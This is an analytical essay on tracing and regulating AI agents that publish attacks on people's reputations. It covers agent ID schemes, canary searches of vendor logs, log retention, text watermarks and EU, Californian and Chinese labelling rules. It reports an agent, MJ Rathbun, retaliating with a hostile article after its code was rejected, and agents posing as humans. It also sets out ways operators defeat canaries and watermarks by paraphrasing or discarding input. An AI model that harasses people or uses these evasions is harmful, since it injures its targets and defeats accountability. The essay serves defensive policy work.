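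The draft bill covers what an agent posts for its user as well as commerce, so Goodman (2026) slightly understates its reach in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* when she describes it as focused on commerce only. She is more persuasive about the records, arguing that reliable accounts of why an agent acted as it did are not yet available, and that when several agents interact it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them.

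The bill would affect reputational attacks mainly through its rules on when platforms can refuse agents. A large platform (one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month) could turn away any agent whose provider had not registered. Platforms can already refuse agents, but the bill would limit large platforms' power to refuse registered ones. They could still exclude an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", but a single article like the one about Shambaugh might not meet that standard.

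### Operators who do not enrol

An operator planning an attack has no reason to register an agent for it. In China, registration is voluntary under present law and the system does not prohibit unregistered agents. He and colleagues expect the pressure to enrol to grow only as more services ask for a credential. An operator who does need a credential can pay or pressure someone else to enrol as the responsible person. Because the facial check happens once per person, one stand-in can cover any number of agents. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, as happened with earlier real-name systems.

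Careless operators are easier to enrol if registration is part of the normal setup. Someone who starts an agent and leaves it unattended for a week will probably accept the installer's defaults. Bryan Jacobs objected when Wikipedia's editors tried to find out who ran his agent, but he then answered reporters under his own name, so a pseudonymous registration might well not have deterred him.

Registration can also fail when agents go beyond their operator's intentions. AISI could have openly registered all the agents in its hacking test, and they could still have acted under invented names, because a credential helps only where an agent presents it. An agent with a browser and an email address can open an ordinary account alongside its registered one, unless the platform asks new users for some kind of proof.

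Schemes therefore depend on platforms that refuse unregistered agents or show their posts to fewer people. An operator who wants an audience then has to register the agent, use someone else's name or pass the agent off as a person. A scheme can work even if many platforms don't take part, because losing access to the place where the audience is would seriously hinder an attacker. MJ Rathbun, for example, could have put its article on any free web host, but it reached matplotlib's developers by linking to the article from the closed pull request.

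It would hinder Ines's attacker less. A page on an obscure host can stay up until someone searches for her name, and a refusal by the local history archive would not affect that page. Ines would need search engines to demote pages from unregistered agents, but they have even less information than the host about who wrote a page.

### Telling agents from people

A platform can turn away an unregistered agent only if it can recognize one. Some agents identify themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, signs its web requests so that a site can confirm where they came from. But a missing signature doesn't prove that a visitor is an unregistered agent, because people's browsers don't send one either.

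When an account publishes an attack, it is hard to tell from its behaviour whether it is an agent. A 59-hour run of activity showed that MJ Rathbun was an agent, but most of that run came after its article appeared, and the hours before would have fitted a person's working day. HermeneuticMind, the suspected agent on Wikipedia, made its traffic look as if it came from ordinary homes. Platforms also can't simply block all automated traffic, because much of it is presumably harmless. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report by Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human.

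The alternative is a proof-of-personhood check, which lets account holders show that they are human, and ideally that they have only one account, without giving the platform a name. The check might rely on a government document, a scan of the face or eye, or people who vouch for one another. If everyone who posts has to be either a registered agent or a verified person, an unregistered agent can no longer post just by not disclosing that it is an agent.

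The check identifies who opened the account but not who is using it. MJ Rathbun's operator could have passed it and then handed the account to the agent. GitHub's rule that a human must create each account has the same gap. A check repeated before each publication would be harder to evade, because the operator would have to be in front of a camera each time. MJ Rathbun's operator, who denied reading the article before it went online, would at least have had to be present when it was published. Few people would put up with this for every comment, but a platform could require it only for new accounts or for publishing a web page.

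Limiting each person to one account may be more useful than proving that they are human, because it would make bans effective even when people register under pseudonyms. A banned operator would need another person to register each new account, whereas today a new email address is enough.

Identity schemes also burden people who have attacked nobody. Hadfield and colleagues list the trouble of proving that one is not an agent as a drawback of ID systems. According to He and colleagues, facial checks shut out people whom the software fails to recognise, and these failures affect some demographic groups more than others. Anonymous speakers also risk losing their anonymity. Demoting an account is gentler than refusing it, because a person whom the platform mistakes for an agent loses some readers but keeps the account.

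### MJ Rathbun with an agent ID

If the operator of MJ Rathbun had enrolled in an identity scheme, and GitHub had required the agent's credential before letting it submit code or publish pages, Shambaugh's options would have depended on the scheme's design.

| Design | What Shambaugh could learn without a court | Who could get the operator's name | How someone could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
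| Workshop proposal (Hadfield and colleagues) | That the agent had a registered principal, plus any part of the profile open to him | Anyone whose request the registry accepts, or only a court if the data are in escrow | GitHub blocks the identifier |
| China's national system (He and colleagues) | That a verified person stood behind the agent, if GitHub shared its record | A legal authority that compels both agencies | GitHub blocks the agent, or a government agency asks SIC to revoke the credential |
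| Decentralised identifier (Ramil and colleagues) | The agent's public key and any credential open to view | A court, if some known body had checked the human who authorised the agent | GitHub blocks the identifier, or the human's authorisation runs out |

The AI AGENT Act would have added little. The operator would have counted as a provider only if GitHub was large enough for the law to cover and the agent had connected through the special interface. The operator would have kept the record of the agent's actions.

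No design would have settled the dispute over who decided on the attack. The private key sits on the operator's machine, so a valid signature shows only that someone or something there used it. It doesn't show whether the agent acted alone, the operator dictated the article, or a person registered an agent and then wrote everything by hand. The workshop's profile includes a statement of the agent's goal, but MJ Rathbun's would presumably have mentioned contributions to scientific software, which was accurate and would not have warned anyone.

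An ID might have helped most during the six-day wait for the operator to come forward. A registry that can contact the operator could forward a request to switch off the agent without revealing the operator's name or involving a court. None of the three proposals describes such a service, which seems to be an oversight.

It is hard to judge whether this operator would have enrolled. The operator stayed anonymous even when coming forward, so they would probably have avoided a registry that showed their name to platforms. But someone who saw the project as an experiment and did not expect trouble might have accepted a pseudonymous registry.

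Even if the operator had not enrolled, a rule against unregistered agents could have worked, because MJ Rathbun identified itself as running on OpenClaw. GitHub could have blocked it before it submitted any code to matplotlib, so Shambaugh would have had nothing to reject. But such a rule gives operators a reason to tell their agents not to disclose that they are agents, and future agents might behave more like HermeneuticMind.

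## Tracing an agent through the model vendor's logs

An agent ID helps only if the operator registers the agent before it attacks anyone. A vendor that hosts a model normally logs each call to it, whether or not the operator wants to be found. The log may also contain the operator's instructions, which none of the identity schemes would record. Those instructions could have settled the argument over who decided to attack Shambaugh. The right session is hard to find, because Shambaugh could see only the article and the vendor could see only the account.

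Chocron and colleagues propose tracing the agent with a canary, a distinctive signal that someone plants in text the agent will read. When the agent passes the text to its model, the signal enters the vendor's log, where the vendor can search for it. A watermark in the agent's output could not replace the canary, because it could at best identify the model, which many customers share.

### From a planted signal to an account

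Ines could not run such a search herself. In the proposal, an "authority" acts for her, which might be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another organisation that the vendor has agreed to deal with. The vendor records each request for later audit, limits how many it accepts, and does not tell the operator about them.

The authority first injects the canary. If the agent answers messages, the authority can send it the canary in a message. If the agent only visits sites of its own choosing, the authority has to predict where it will go next, leave the canary there, and set up a monitor that records when the agent reads it. Predicting this is easy when the agent keeps returning to the same person or page, and much harder when the authority knows only its general habits. A wrong guess wastes the attempt but does not implicate anyone.

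The authority then sends every participating vendor a request containing the canary and a narrow period around the time the agent read it. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that period, and the authority does not see unrelated sessions. The vendor returns a ranked list of matches or itself acts on the list by warning, slowing or suspending an account.

Suppose the agent that accused Ines is still emailing the archive about its rejected entries. The archive's email provider, acting as the authority, helps her send a reply containing a case number that appears nowhere else. The agent answers two minutes later. The provider asks the model vendors to search sessions from those few minutes for the number, and one of them finds it in a paying customer's session.

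### Exact strings and recognisable content

The case number is a lexical canary, a distinctive string that the vendor finds by exact matching. If the string is random and long enough, it will practically never turn up by accident. Chocron and colleagues recovered every such string that reached the model in their tests. But some strings don't reach it, because speech recognition can transcribe a code wrongly, a browsing tool can strip out hidden parts of a page, and an agent may replace old messages with summaries. Canaries in visible text reached the model most often. Even when a language model condensed the page first, the best-placed canaries got through more than 60% of the time.

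An operator who expects a lexical canary can destroy it by having another program paraphrase everything the agent reads. A semantic canary is meant to survive paraphrasing because it is a property of the content, such as a caller's anger or the purpose and layout of a web page. The vendor detects it with a classifier trained to recognise it. Many callers are angry, so one property does not identify anybody. The authority therefore draws a secret random set of *k* properties from a longer list, and the vendor reports a match if a session shows at least *m* of them (for example, three of five). A higher *m* produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

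The operator can know the whole list of 30 properties, because only which five are drawn is secret, and there are 142,506 possible draws. Chocron and colleagues keep only properties that are about equally common in ordinary content, so that none looks planted. They also pick properties that matter to the agent's task, so that removing them makes the agent worse at its job.

### Tests in three settings

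The conversation test used 200,000 synthetic chats of twelve turns each. For each canary, a language model rewrote one of the user's messages. In the web test, Chocron and colleagues added properties to 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 untouched pages. In the hacking test, an agent had to find hidden codes in 15 practice challenges, and the canaries were on the challenge pages.

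The table gives results for five planted properties. "Reworded" means the operator had everything paraphrased without knowing the list of properties. "Properties replaced" means the operator knew the list and changed every property they found to a different one.

| Test | Matches required | Found, text untouched | Found, text reworded | Found, properties replaced | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
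| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |

The false match rate for the web is too high to be useful, but the vendor can require all five properties. Doing so lowers false matches to 2.0%, but it also lowers recovery to 86.3%.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The same small model wrote the conversations and inserted the canaries, and real people's messages may be harder to classify. The hacking figures at this setting come from only 28 marked sessions, and the false-match rate comes from 150 unmarked ones, so one more false match would raise that rate by 0.7 percentage points. In both the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones. A classifier has more chances to find a given property in a longer text, and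 Chocron and colleagues did not compare texts of equal length to separate this effect from that of the canaries. Real agents also often process far more text than a twelve-turn chat contains, which could raise the false-match rate.

### Operators who rewrite what the agent reads

Replacing properties worked best in conversations because a short message shows each property in only one or two places. A web page shows its purpose in its menus, headings and body text, so a rewrite usually leaves some signs of the original purpose.

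Rewriting has drawbacks, though Chocron and colleagues measured them with more canaries than the five in the table. In conversations with nine canaries, replacing properties more than doubled the length of the messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. Recovery fell only to 85%, because more canaries survive when there are nine. In the hacking test, rewriting lowered the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six canaries and from 31% to 9% with seven. These rates are noisy. Without rewriting, the agent solved 46% of challenges with no canaries, 50% with three and 21% with five.

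An operator can also defeat the search by discarding any content with too many of the listed properties. But ordinary content has these properties too, so at strict settings the operator would have to discard 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of hacking sessions.

These drawbacks would deter a scammer more than someone attacking a reputation. A scam agent has to respond to its victim's mood and questions, so it needs most of what the victim writes. An agent writing a hostile article needs only a name and a few facts about the person, so it can ignore the tone of what it reads and discard most of the pages it finds. Losing names and numbers would matter more, but the operator's software could swap the target's name for a placeholder and put it back before publication. Garbled details may not bother the operator much, since an article full of errors can still hurt the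 target.

### Innocent accounts that match

Even a low rate of false matches can implicate many innocent sessions when the vendor searches a large number of them. In the conversation test, one strict setting, which required six matches out of nine, found 79% of marked conversations and falsely matched 0.2% of unmarked ones. Suppose 10,000 sessions were active during the search window and one belonged to the attacker. The vendor would expect about 20 innocent sessions to match (10,000 × 0.002), and the attacker's session would have a 79% chance of matching. A match picked at random would have only about a 1 in 26 chance of being the attacker's.

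A second injection helps a great deal if the errors are independent, so that an account falsely matched in the first search is no more likely than any other to be falsely matched in the second. The vendor then keeps only the accounts that match both times. Of the 20 innocent accounts that matched the first time, 0.2% would match again, or 0.04 on average. The chance of finding the attacker both times is 0.79 × 0.79, or 62%. An account that matched twice would have about a 94% chance of being the right one.

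Several searches with a looser rule can do even better. The table shows the same calculation for both rules, assuming independent errors and 10,000 sessions that are active every time.

| Injections that must all match | 6 of 9: attacker found | 6 of 9: innocent matches | 3 of 5: attacker found | 3 of 5: innocent matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 20 | 96% | 150 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.04 | 93% | 2.3 |
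| 3 | 49% | under 0.001 | 90% | 0.03 |

In practice the errors would not be fully independent. A long session has many properties, so it may match whichever ones the authority draws. In the hacking test, an ordinary session set off an average of 6.3 of the 28 property detectors. Drawing new properties for each injection reduces this problem but does not remove it. Misses will also tend to repeat, because an operator who rewrites the first canary will probably rewrite the second. A large vendor may also have more than 10,000 sessions to search. With a million, the strict rule would produce about 2,000 innocent matches after one injection and four after two.

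When an attack names its target, the vendor can also search the matching sessions for that name, a step the tests don't include. The session that produced the article about Ines very likely contains her name, so checking the 20 matches for it will probably leave one or none. This fails if the operator used a placeholder instead of her name or if the vendor has no readable log.

How many false matches are tolerable depends on what the vendor does with them. An email asking 20 customers to check their agents does little harm. Suspending all 20 accounts would be unfair to at least 19 customers, and giving their names to an angry target of the attack could expose them to the kind of harassment the search was supposed to stop. Chocron and colleagues want each match reviewed by the vendor's abuse team or through a legal process before anyone acts on it.

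### Searching for a published attack

The target may already have supplied a canary without meaning to. Shambaugh's comment closing the pull request and Ines's rejection notice both preceded the attack, and the agent presumably read them. Chocron and colleagues allow any sufficiently long passage of the agent's input to serve as a lexical canary if it is unique within the search window. That window would run from when the target sent the message to when the article appeared. For Ines this is about a day. Searching a day of logs is more work for the vendor than searching a few minutes, but it hardly increases the risk of a false match.

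Her notice went only to the agent, so a match would be strong evidence. But Shambaugh's comment was public, so other people's coding assistants could have read it too. A match on it would show only that a session had read the comment, and the vendor would need to check whether the model then wrote the article. An archive or code host could make such searches easier by putting a random reference code in every rejection it sends. The code would take almost no effort to add, and it would already be in place if an agent retaliated.

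The vendor could also search its logs for the text of the article. If a hosted model wrote the article, its sentences should be in the vendor's record of outputs, unless the operator had another model reword them afterwards. The vendor could look for a few unusual sentences in outputs from the hours before publication, when nobody else could have copied them from the page. Chocron and colleagues argue that the signal must travel from the authority into the agent, but this seems too strict for published text.

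OpenAI appears to have carried out a similar search for US investigators. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes an undercover agent who chatted with the unidentified administrator of several child abuse sites. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. Investigators then obtained a warrant for the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific long responses. OpenAI apparently complied and sent a spreadsheet of data. Neither the spreadsheet's contents nor how far back OpenAI can search in this way is public.

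If one passage is not enough to trace an agent, the agent must stay active long enough to read another. MJ Rathbun stayed active, and a reply on GitHub could have included a canary. On Wikipedia, the editor's first stopping string reached the model, so a canary presumably would have too. The second string failed, however, so the opportunity to plant a canary may be brief. An agent that publishes one article and never returns can be traced only through what it had already read or written.

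The request also has to reach every vendor the agent used. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several, so the company whose model read Shambaugh's comment may not be the one whose model wrote the article. With five vendors and 10,000 sessions at each, a single strict semantic search would produce about 100 false matches. Searching for a random code avoids these, but no search will find a session at a vendor that refuses to take part, or one that ran on the operator's own computer.

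### How long the logs last

A target usually has between one and two months before the model vendor deletes the relevant logs. Anthropic keeps API data for 30 days by default (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*), as does OpenAI. Google keeps prompts and responses sent to its Gemini models through the API for 55 days (*Abuse monitoring*).

Anthropic keeps content longer, for up to two years, if its classifiers flag it as a breach of the usage policy. But they might well not have flagged the article about Shambaugh, which looked like an angry blog post and came from an agent with no obviously malicious instructions. OpenAI may keep logs past 30 days if reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. A target would therefore be wise to ask immediately for logs to be preserved, before working out who is responsible, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would act on a stranger's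 request.

For some customers, the vendor has no content to search. OpenAI offers approved customers Zero Data Retention, under which it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar arrangement, with exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse. Hobbyists are unlikely to have either arrangement, but they can more easily avoid having their text logged by using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. By default, OpenRouter stores details such as the length and timing of each request but not the text. Its users can also choose only model hosts that do not routinely keep content. Chocron and colleagues list OpenRouter among the vendors their protocol covers, but under these settings neither OpenRouter nor the host would have any text to search. OpenRouter might still narrow down the accounts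 by the timing and length of their requests.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes how the two largest American vendors have moved in opposite directions on data retention for their most advanced models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models, even for customers who otherwise have zero retention. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The rule will be of limited help against reputational attacks, because much weaker models can write a hostile article.

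If a customer uses these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in that company's cloud, so a request for it might have to go to that company as well. Google Cloud, however, requires its customers to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

OpenAI is trying to detect misuse without keeping readable logs. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and gives OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of a problem. The content stays on the customer's systems or under encryption keys the customer controls. Such software could in principle look for a canary without anyone reading the text, but OpenAI describes it only as a way to detect misuse. If investigators need the content, the customer decides whether to share it, and in Ines's case the customer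 could be the person who attacked her.

### Who can ask for a search

Vendors already have ways to deal with a customer whose agent misbehaves. Google scans API use for harassment and other breaches of its rules, and its staff may review anything flagged. Google may then email the customer, limit or suspend access or, as a last resort, close the account. The same steps would be appropriate after a canary match.

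But this process starts with Google's own detection, not with an outsider's request as a canary search does. Google says it uses logged content only to enforce its policies and make legally required disclosures. A search on behalf of someone facing harassment would arguably count as enforcement. Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors will accept requests from approved authorities, but they tested their detectors on their own data, not inside any vendor's systems.

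It is difficult for a private person to get the logs through the courts. OpenAI's law enforcement policy requires requests to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the account, which a target who needs a canary search does not have. The warrant in the child abuse case suggests that a sufficiently distinctive exchange can be used instead. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that American law requires the government to get a warrant to obtain prompts and responses. OpenAI's policy also requires a warrant for these, while xAI's mentions subpoenas and court orders as well. Ines cannot get a warrant herself, and the police may have little interest in a false story about a local archive. She has a better chance of the vendor searching its own logs and acting on the account without giving her any of the content.

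Reverse searches, which start from information such as a piece of text and work back to a person, are also legally contested. American police have used them to ask Google who searched for a particular phrase or who was near a crime scene. Pfefferkorn considers the ChatGPT warrant acceptable because it was so specific that a false match was very unlikely. She contrasts it with a request for everyone who looked up a street address, which could include party guests and a pizza delivery driver as well as an arsonist. A search for a lexical canary is specific in the same way as the ChatGPT warrant, but a search for a semantic canary that returns 20 innocent accounts is closer to the street address request.

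The courts have not settled how far such searches may go. Pennsylvania's highest court upheld one based on search terms in a rape investigation, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the police conduct a search under the Constitution when they obtain a person's phone location data from Google. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the court did not decide whether the warrant in that case, which covered everyone in an area, was valid. These limits apply to the government, so they would restrict the police more than a vendor searching its own records to enforce its own rules.

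Frequent requests could also lead vendors to keep less data. Location warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, and Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. Pfefferkorn presents this as a lesson for AI companies' lawyers. If the companies follow Google's example, their customers will have more privacy, but people in Ines's position will lose the records they need to find an attacker.

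## Labels that mark content or accounts as AI

Anyone who sees an AI label learns that a machine was involved, whereas vendor logs are searched only when somebody asks. MJ Rathbun was openly an AI agent, but Shambaugh did not know who was responsible for it, and most labels do not include that information.

*Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) describes a similar case in journalism, quoting Alberto Puliafito on "Dr." Aria Bloom. This fictional reporter is no longer presented as having a doctorate and now appears as an "AI Research Agent". Readers can tell that she is not a person, but they still have no named person to hold accountable for her stories.

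### Notices, badges and machine-readable marks

A notice is a visible line or icon that the operator, the agent or the platform can add to a single post. It is the easiest label to lose, because anyone can copy the text to another site without it, and an operator can tell the agent not to write one.

A badge marks a whole account as automated. The account holder switches it on, or the platform adds it after approving or detecting a bot. It covers even one-line comments, but it does not carry over to other sites. If MJ Rathbun's GitHub account had carried a badge, someone who opened the article from a link on social media might never have seen the badge. An operator can also avoid the badge by opening a new account and posing as a person. A platform could make badges more useful to a target by linking each one to the account of whoever runs the agent, but that would be a small identity scheme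 and would have the same weaknesses as other identity schemes.

A machine-readable mark is included in content for software to detect. The company that supplies the model or AI service normally adds it. Some marks are metadata, information stored in a file alongside the content. Metadata suits images better than text, because an agent that publishes an article usually sends the host plain text, with no file to hold the metadata. A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting but may not survive rewriting.

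### Testing a text for a watermark

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a large vocabulary. In a common watermarking scheme, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to pick out part of the vocabulary before each choice, and makes the tokens in that part slightly more likely. The selection changes at every step, so readers notice nothing odd. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the selections and count how many of the text's tokens fall within them. The test is

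$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens tested, γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that the software marks at each step, and *g* is the number of marked tokens in the text. A text without the watermark should contain about γ*T* marked tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number, so *z* measures how many standard deviations the text lies above what chance would produce.

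The article about Shambaugh had about 1,100 words, or roughly 1,500 tokens. With γ = 0.25, chance alone would produce 375 marked tokens, with a standard deviation of 16.8. If a watermark had raised the share of marked tokens to 45%, or 675, *z* would be (675 − 375) / 16.8, or about 18, which unmarked text would almost never reach. If the operator then had another model paraphrase the article and the share fell to 27%, or 405 tokens, *z* would be about 1.8. Roughly 1 in 27 unmarked texts would score that high, so a platform that acted on such scores would wrongly accuse many human writers.

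A more cautious platform might require a *z* of 4, which only about 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts would reach. At 45%, a passage of 75 tokens would be enough to get there. At 27%, it would take 7,500 tokens, or five articles as long as the one about Shambaugh. A platform might manage that by testing all of an account's posts together, but the target of a single article could not. (These figures treat the tokens as independent. Repeated phrases break that assumption and can inflate the score.)

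A low watermark score does not prove that a human wrote the text. Another model may have reworded it, or the original model may not have watermarked it, for example because an operator ran a downloaded model without watermarking. The test also needs the right key, so someone who does not know which model wrote an article has to try each vendor's detector.

### Why a watermark does not identify the account

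Even a z-score of 18 points only to the model, because a vendor that uses one key per model puts the same pattern into every customer's text. Ines would still learn which vendor to approach. Only that vendor would then need to run the kind of search that Chocron and colleagues propose, and fewer innocent accounts would match.

A vendor could in principle give each account its own key and test an article against all of them. With a million accounts and a threshold of 4, about 32 innocent accounts would match each article. Raising the threshold to 6 would reduce that to about one innocent match per thousand articles. An unedited article with a score of 18 would still exceed that threshold, but the paraphrased one would not, so the watermark could identify only operators who don't reword their text.

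European guidance discourages such a design. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the marking duty in the EU's AI Act as focusing on how content was made, "not on who created the content". They add that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. This is sensible, because a mark tied to an account could link everything a person had written with AI help, including anonymous posts that attack nobody. But it means the legally required mark doesn't help with the last step of attribution, for which the target still needs the vendor's logs.

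### The duties in Europe, California and China

The AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. An operator will therefore usually be a deployer, unless they use the system for a personal, non-professional activity.

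| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | Text covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | Yes, in direct interaction | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate content | Add machine-readable marks and make them detectable | Most text, but not source code or very short outputs | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
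| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Visibly label deepfakes and some published text | Only text informing the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of generative systems with over a million monthly users | Offer a free detection tool and disclosures in content | No | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Add visible labels and metadata, check for them, and declare AI content | Yes | 1 September 2025 |

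The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set the later European date. The extra time applies only to the machine-readable marks, so from August an older agent still had to disclose that it was an AI. Texts published before 2 August 2026 need no label, so the article about Shambaugh is exempt.

Companies can show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. One section covers marking by providers, and the other covers labelling by deployers and includes an optional EU icon. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally requires providers to use several layers of marking. This is consistent with the statement in Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency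 rules for AI-generated content* that the Commission has not identified any single technique that meets the Act's standards. The Act requires marks to be as robust as is technically feasible, but marks on text may not be very robust to paraphrasing.

#### Personal use and matters of public interest

The visible label is the one Ines's neighbours would notice, but it has the largest gaps. The Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's examples of excluded use include an individual making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. Use counts as professional if it brings in money regularly or forms part of someone's business, trade, occupation or freelance work. MJ Rathbun's operator, who described a social experiment, would probably have been exempt, as would someone who used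 an agent to attack a neighbour or former partner, unless that use was professional.

The exclusion does not depend on whether the operator meant harm. It removes only a labelling duty, and other laws, including those on defamation, still apply to a private attacker.

An operator who acts professionally has to label text only if it informs the public on matters of public interest. The Commission interprets this fairly broadly. It counts local matters, and its list includes public administration, scientific and cultural developments, and anything else in those fields that the public may debate. A story about bribes at a public archive would probably qualify. The article about Shambaugh might, because it presented one rejected request as a problem with how open-source projects treat AI. An article about somebody's divorce would probably not, although it could harm them just as much.

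Text that a human has reviewed is also exempt. The reviewer has to examine the substance and at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. Somebody must also hold editorial responsibility, and the Commission wants the identity and contact details of that person, organisation or office to be easy to find. A company can therefore leave the label off a reviewed AI-written article if it gives readers someone to contact. If nobody reviews the article, the company must add the label, but this rule does not require it to say who is responsible, even though contact details would help Ines more than a label.

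#### Marks and disclosures by agents

As written, the provider's duties have fewer gaps. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on generated text whatever its subject and whether or not the user is a professional. The Commission applies this duty to agents whose actions produce text that people will read. The duty would have covered MJ Rathbun's article and comments, but not its code.

It is much less clear who would have had to add the mark. Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them, and the Commission only encourages model companies to build marks into their models. Free, open-source systems must comply, with an exception for free components that are not themselves AI systems. MJ Rathbun consisted of a free agent program and models from several vendors. If neither the program nor the models counted as the system, the provider was arguably the person who put them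 together. The personal-use exclusion would not exempt that person, because it covers only deployers' duties. A hobbyist could then be responsible for watermarking an agent's prose, which few hobbyists know how to do, and I would not expect many regulators to pursue such cases.

The guidelines' rules for agents that interact with people are the most relevant to Shambaugh's problem. The provider must design such an agent to disclose that it is artificial and to name the person on whose behalf it acts. The Commission's examples of systems that interact directly with people include coding agents and bots on social networks. If the provider cannot predict when an agent will interact with a person, the agent should identify itself whenever such an interaction is reasonably likely. On this reading, an agent like MJ Rathbun would have had to identify its operator when it commented on the closed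 pull request.

There are several reasons to doubt that this would work. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, so a provider could argue that the Commission has added the part about the operator. The duty also falls on whoever designs the agent, but the operator can often change the agent's instructions. If the software asks for a name during setup and repeats whatever the operator types, the operator can give a false one. The Commission suggests that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible, and mentions the EU's digital identity wallets as one way to do this. A label of that kind would be an agent ID, which works only for operators who enrol.

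#### Enforcement

Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, so Ines has a free alternative to a lawsuit. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. But the authority has to identify the deployer before it can fine them, and it starts with the same web page and throwaway email address that Ines has. It would have more success against a well-known vendor that failed to mark its output.

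The page's host does not have to label content if it only distributes what others create. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. It also says that a label should not affect whether a host treats content as illegal. Labelling a libellous page is therefore no defence for an attacker, and Ines cannot get a lawful page removed because it lacks a label.

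#### California and China

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) would not help against a written attack. The detection tool it requires covers images, video and audio, but not text, which an earlier version of the bill had included. The act could matter if an agent illustrated its article with a fabricated photograph. Even then, the visible disclosure is an option that companies must offer their users, and an attacker would decline it.

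China's rules go furthest towards tracing. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them in March 2025. AI services must add visible labels to text as well as to images, audio and video. They must also put the service's name or code and a reference number for the content into the file's metadata. Platforms check the metadata of what people upload. If they find no mark, but the user declares that AI produced the content or the platform detects signs that it did, they label it as possible or suspected AI content. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

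The reference number could lead a vendor directly to the right record, which a shared watermark cannot do. But the number is in the metadata, so it is lost when an agent pastes its article into a web page. A target may get more help from the requirement that a service keep the related logs for at least six months when a user asks for content without a visible label. The default at Anthropic and OpenAI is 30 days. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they would not have applied to MJ Rathbun's operator unless one of the models came from such a service.

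### Whether a label changes what readers believe

The best evidence, from an experiment on political messages, suggests that readers don't discount a message because it is labeled as AI-written, so a label may not protect a target in this way. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

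Gallegos and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) found that messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and that labels made no significant difference to this effect. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so inattention or distrust does not explain these results.

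A label might matter more on an accusation against a person than on an argument about policy. Readers can judge for themselves whether a reason for paying athletes is a good one, but they have to rely on the source to know whether Ines took a bribe. The experiment's AI label also described an expert model, which is more flattering than a plain notice that a bot wrote the page. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* adds that the messages were deliberately factual and logical. It also notes that the data date from 2024 and that people's trust in AI may have changed since then.

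Labels may even help a false story. The Debrief reports on another experiment, in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. If that result holds for accusations, labeling the false page about Ines would make it more believable, and labeling a correction she wrote with a chatbot's help would make it less so. The result is surprising and should be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it. Still, neither experiment supports relying on a label to reduce the harm of an attack, and some readers sided with MJ Rathbun knowing that it was a machine.

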